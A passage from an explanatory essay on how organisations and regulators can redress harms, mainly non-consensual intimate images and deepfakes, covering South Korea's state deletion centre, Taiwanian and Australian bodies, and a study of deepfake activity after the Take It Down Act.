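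Repaying claimants for their time is fair to those who finish, but it barely changes the company's incentive, because the company still pays nothing to the 300 people who gave up. If it also had to find those 300 people and pay each the $400 it owes them, its saving would fall to $16,000, which the cost of the search could easily use up. Claimants therefore gain much more from the two duties together than from repayment for time alone.

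A flat sum is better than an hourly claim because documenting hours gives claimants more paperwork. Robodebt's $1,750 payments were flat sums, but people with larger losses still need a way to claim more.

### Figures, and a regulator that goes looking

An organisation should publish how many claims it received, how long they took, how many decisions it reversed and how many remedies it carried out. It should also publish an estimate, based on a random audit, of how many people it harmed, so that readers can calculate the share of harms it corrected. In the earlier example, an agency with an 80% reversal rate would have to report that it had corrected 80 errors out of about 1,000, or 8%. Publishing these figures doesn't directly reduce claimants' work, but it shows attrition to people who can act on it.

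South Korea requires internet companies to report on illegal sexual images. The 2025 reports cover 83 operators, which deleted or blocked about 141,000 items, 22.2% fewer than the year before, according to Kim (2026). The government attributes the fall to the companies' systems for preventing distribution, but companies may also have detected less or people may have reported less. A public centre that requests deletions for victims made 5.9% more requests in the same year. The two figures cover different sites and need not agree, but they show that a total is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much harmful material exists.

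Publishing removal requests can also hurt claimants. Park (2026) reported in *Korea's Gender Ministry mulls legal action against Google* that Google shared removal requests with an American research database, which put some of them online with identifying details still attached. These requests reportedly included Korean victims' names, workplaces, schools and phone numbers, along with accounts of what had happened to them. Korea's Gender Ministry found out on 25 August 2026. Google and the database's operator have since removed or blocked about 200 postings, 15 of which contained identifying information. A transparency rule for NCII should therefore cover totals but not the requests themselves.

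A regulator that waits for complaints misses people who never complain, just as an organisation that counts only appeals misses those who never appeal. Regulators and other government bodies led 220 of the 357 investigations that Xiao and colleagues counted, and imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. They conclude that cases brought by regulators are far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties. Part of this difference arises because regulators with limited budgets pick cases they expect to win. But regulators can also demand documents without first proving an injury, which spares claimants the hardest part of gathering evidence. Penalties normally go to the state, so the law has to provide separately for compensating victims.

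### When the state does the removing

South Korea's National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response does much of the work that other countries leave to victims. *Placing Survivors First*, by Hwang, Han and Kim (2025), describes it as a state-led system whose core service is getting material deleted or blocked, with referrals for counselling, legal help, medical care and police investigation. They wrote the study for the United Nations Development Programme in partnership with the institute that runs the centre, so it is not an independent evaluation.

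The centre supported 10,637 people in 2025, up from 4,973 in 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes* counts 318,020 instances of deletion support that year, an average of about 30 per person. At the 20 minutes per request assumed earlier, the state now does about ten hours of work for each victim. Deepfakes and other edited images made up 9.2% of the recorded harms, and 91.2% of the victims of such images were teenagers or in their twenties.

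The work continues after the first deletion. Of the 9,712 people the centre supported between January and September 2026, 44.5% were receiving continuing support, according to 김 (2026), in *지웠더니 또 나왔다…올해 디지털성범죄 피해 지원 30만건 넘어섰다*, a Korean news report whose title begins "Deleted, but it came back". The centre had 47 staff, or about one for every 207 victims in those nine months. The staff have taken on the psychological strain of looking at the images along with the work, and Hwang and colleagues list burnout among the people who do the deletion work as one of the system's problems.

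Software now does part of this work. Since April 2026 the centre has searched 14 online channels around the clock for sexual exploitation of children and adolescents, using about 220 keywords. An AI system assesses the text and images together and produces an explanation, a staff member decides, and the system then prepares the takedown request. It blurs images unless a worker chooses to see them. Jung (2026) reports in *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* that the average worker now processes 202.1 cases a day, up from 20.8.

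The centre processed 96,210 cases in the six months from April and 45,438 in the whole of 2025, so its monthly rate rose about fourfold, while output per worker rose almost tenfold. That is still a large improvement, and nobody has to file a complaint to benefit from it. The method suits material that is always illegal. Software usually cannot tell whether an adult in a nude picture agreed to its publication, so adult victims will probably still have to come forward.

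The centre cannot force a website to comply, and sites left 28.5% of its takedown requests unfulfilled in 2025. At that rate, a victim with 30 requests would have eight or nine images still online, but the failures are probably concentrated on sites that never comply, which is worse for people whose images are there. At least 95.5% of the sites whose servers the centre could locate were hosted abroad.

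Most of those foreign servers are in the United States, which hosted 70.8% of the 26,658 sites whose locations the centre analysed in 2025. Australia and the Netherlands were a distant second and third. The removal rules of America's Take It Down Act, which have applied only since May 2026, may therefore do more for Korean victims than any Korean law, if the FTC enforces them against these sites. The centre has also linked its system directly to the reporting line of the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and works with Britain's Internet Watch Foundation on servers elsewhere. Both partners deal with child abuse material, so this co-operation helps adults less.

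Taiwan's public centre for sexual images (性影像處理中心) received 1,130 complaints and 2,756 consultations in the first half of 2026, according to its report *案件處理分析*. Staff gave legal advice and suggested how to respond in 86.2% of the consultations, and told people about StopNCII, the hash-matching service, in 61.4%. The centre received more than twice as many consultations as complaints, which suggests that many victims first need somebody to explain their options.

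Australia has given its public body more power. The eSafety Commissioner, its online safety regulator, can order a platform or the person who posted an intimate image to remove it within 24 hours, and can ask a court to fine those who refuse. In September 2025, almost two years after the Commissioner started the case, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women. This system meets the definition of accountability better than the Korean centre because refusal has consequences. But removal orders for intimate images normally depend on the victim complaining or objecting first, and a foreign site with no staff or money in Australia can ignore its courts with little risk.

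A country that combined Korea's caseworkers with Australia's legal powers would still have to decide who pays, because a public removal service shifts the burden from claimants to taxpayers and barely changes platforms' costs. Charging platforms for each valid request that the service has to repeat would give them a reason to act on the first one.

### If the images move elsewhere

Rules that work on large platforms may push abusers towards sites that ignore the law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* tests this with two events from 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it.

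The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each one, they combined ordinary pornography sections from the same site into a weighted average that had tracked the deepfake section before the events. This average, called a synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the events. If the deepfake section then rises above the average, the difference is the estimated effect.

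| Site and section | New posts per week above the estimate | Newly active contributors per week above the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Activity rose on all three sites. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the requests section of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and 86.1% asked for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private people such as wives, classmates and colleagues. Only Website A appears to honour no removal requests, so a claimant whose image moves there loses the remedy the Act gives her elsewhere.

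These numbers are weaker evidence of displacement than they appear. On Website A the rise began in March, before either event, and the study cannot separate the effect of the American law from that of British rules that took effect around the same time. 4chan had been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, had no significant change. Image generators were also improving quickly, and comparing deepfakes with ordinary pornography does not control for that. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images, so they cover reactions to the Act's passage but not its enforcement.

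The study still gives good reason to doubt that passing a law reduces the total number of deepfakes, but much less reason to abandon takedowns. An image on an obscure forum can do great damage if somebody sends the link to the woman's employer, but her colleagues are less likely to come across it there than on Instagram. When a site refuses to remove an image, redress has to go through the companies the site depends on. Search engines can remove its pages from results for the woman's name, and hosting companies can refuse it service, as happened to MrDeepfakes. Sites often find new providers, and their users move to other sites, so a regulator has to keep pursuing them, because a claimant working alone could not keep up.

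### Small firms, false claims and prevention

Smaller companies can reasonably complain about the cost. A hobby forum that receives 30 reports a year, at 20 minutes each, needs only ten hours to review them, but a 48-hour deadline requires someone to be available every weekend. Small firms can afford duties that grow with the number of claims, so it makes more sense to relax fixed duties, such as detailed annual reports. A shared review service could cover weekends for many small sites.

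Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake. Europe's Digital Services Act excuses them from its rules on complaints and dispute settlement, but a small company can run a very large site. Website A has about 2.7 million registered users and may have very few employees. Exemptions should depend on how much harm a service can spread, and its number of users is a better measure of that than its number of employees.

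Making it easier to claim also attracts false claims, particularly if successful claimants receive money. Keeping the flat sum modest and paying it only after a claim succeeds reduces the incentive to file them. Other duties on the list, such as an organisation's search of its own records, create no such risk because they don't depend on anyone filing a claim.

Some people think governments should focus on prevention instead. *디지털 성범죄, 삭제를 넘어 근절로* (서울신문, 2026), a column by a Korean official, argues that deleting images afterwards is not enough and that the state must cut off the distribution and profits of illegal sites. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that speakers at an Amnesty International forum in Seoul pointed out that many offenders are teenagers and called for better education. Others complain that the government does too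 little for victims' recovery, as *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (박, 2026) reports.

There is a strong case for prevention where the organisation controls the cause of the errors. The agency in the earlier example made 1,000 errors and left 920 uncorrected. Simplifying its appeals reduced that to 580. If it instead repaired its software and halved the errors, 460 would remain uncorrected. Doing both would leave 290.

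Xiao and colleagues reply that changes to a system cannot replace redress for the people it has already harmed. Redress also supports such changes, because successful appeals show engineers where the software fails, and an agency that has to find and repay everyone it wronged has a financial reason to wrong fewer people. Even in the best of the four cases, the agency makes 500 errors, and 210 people get a correction only because they had a workable way to ask for one.
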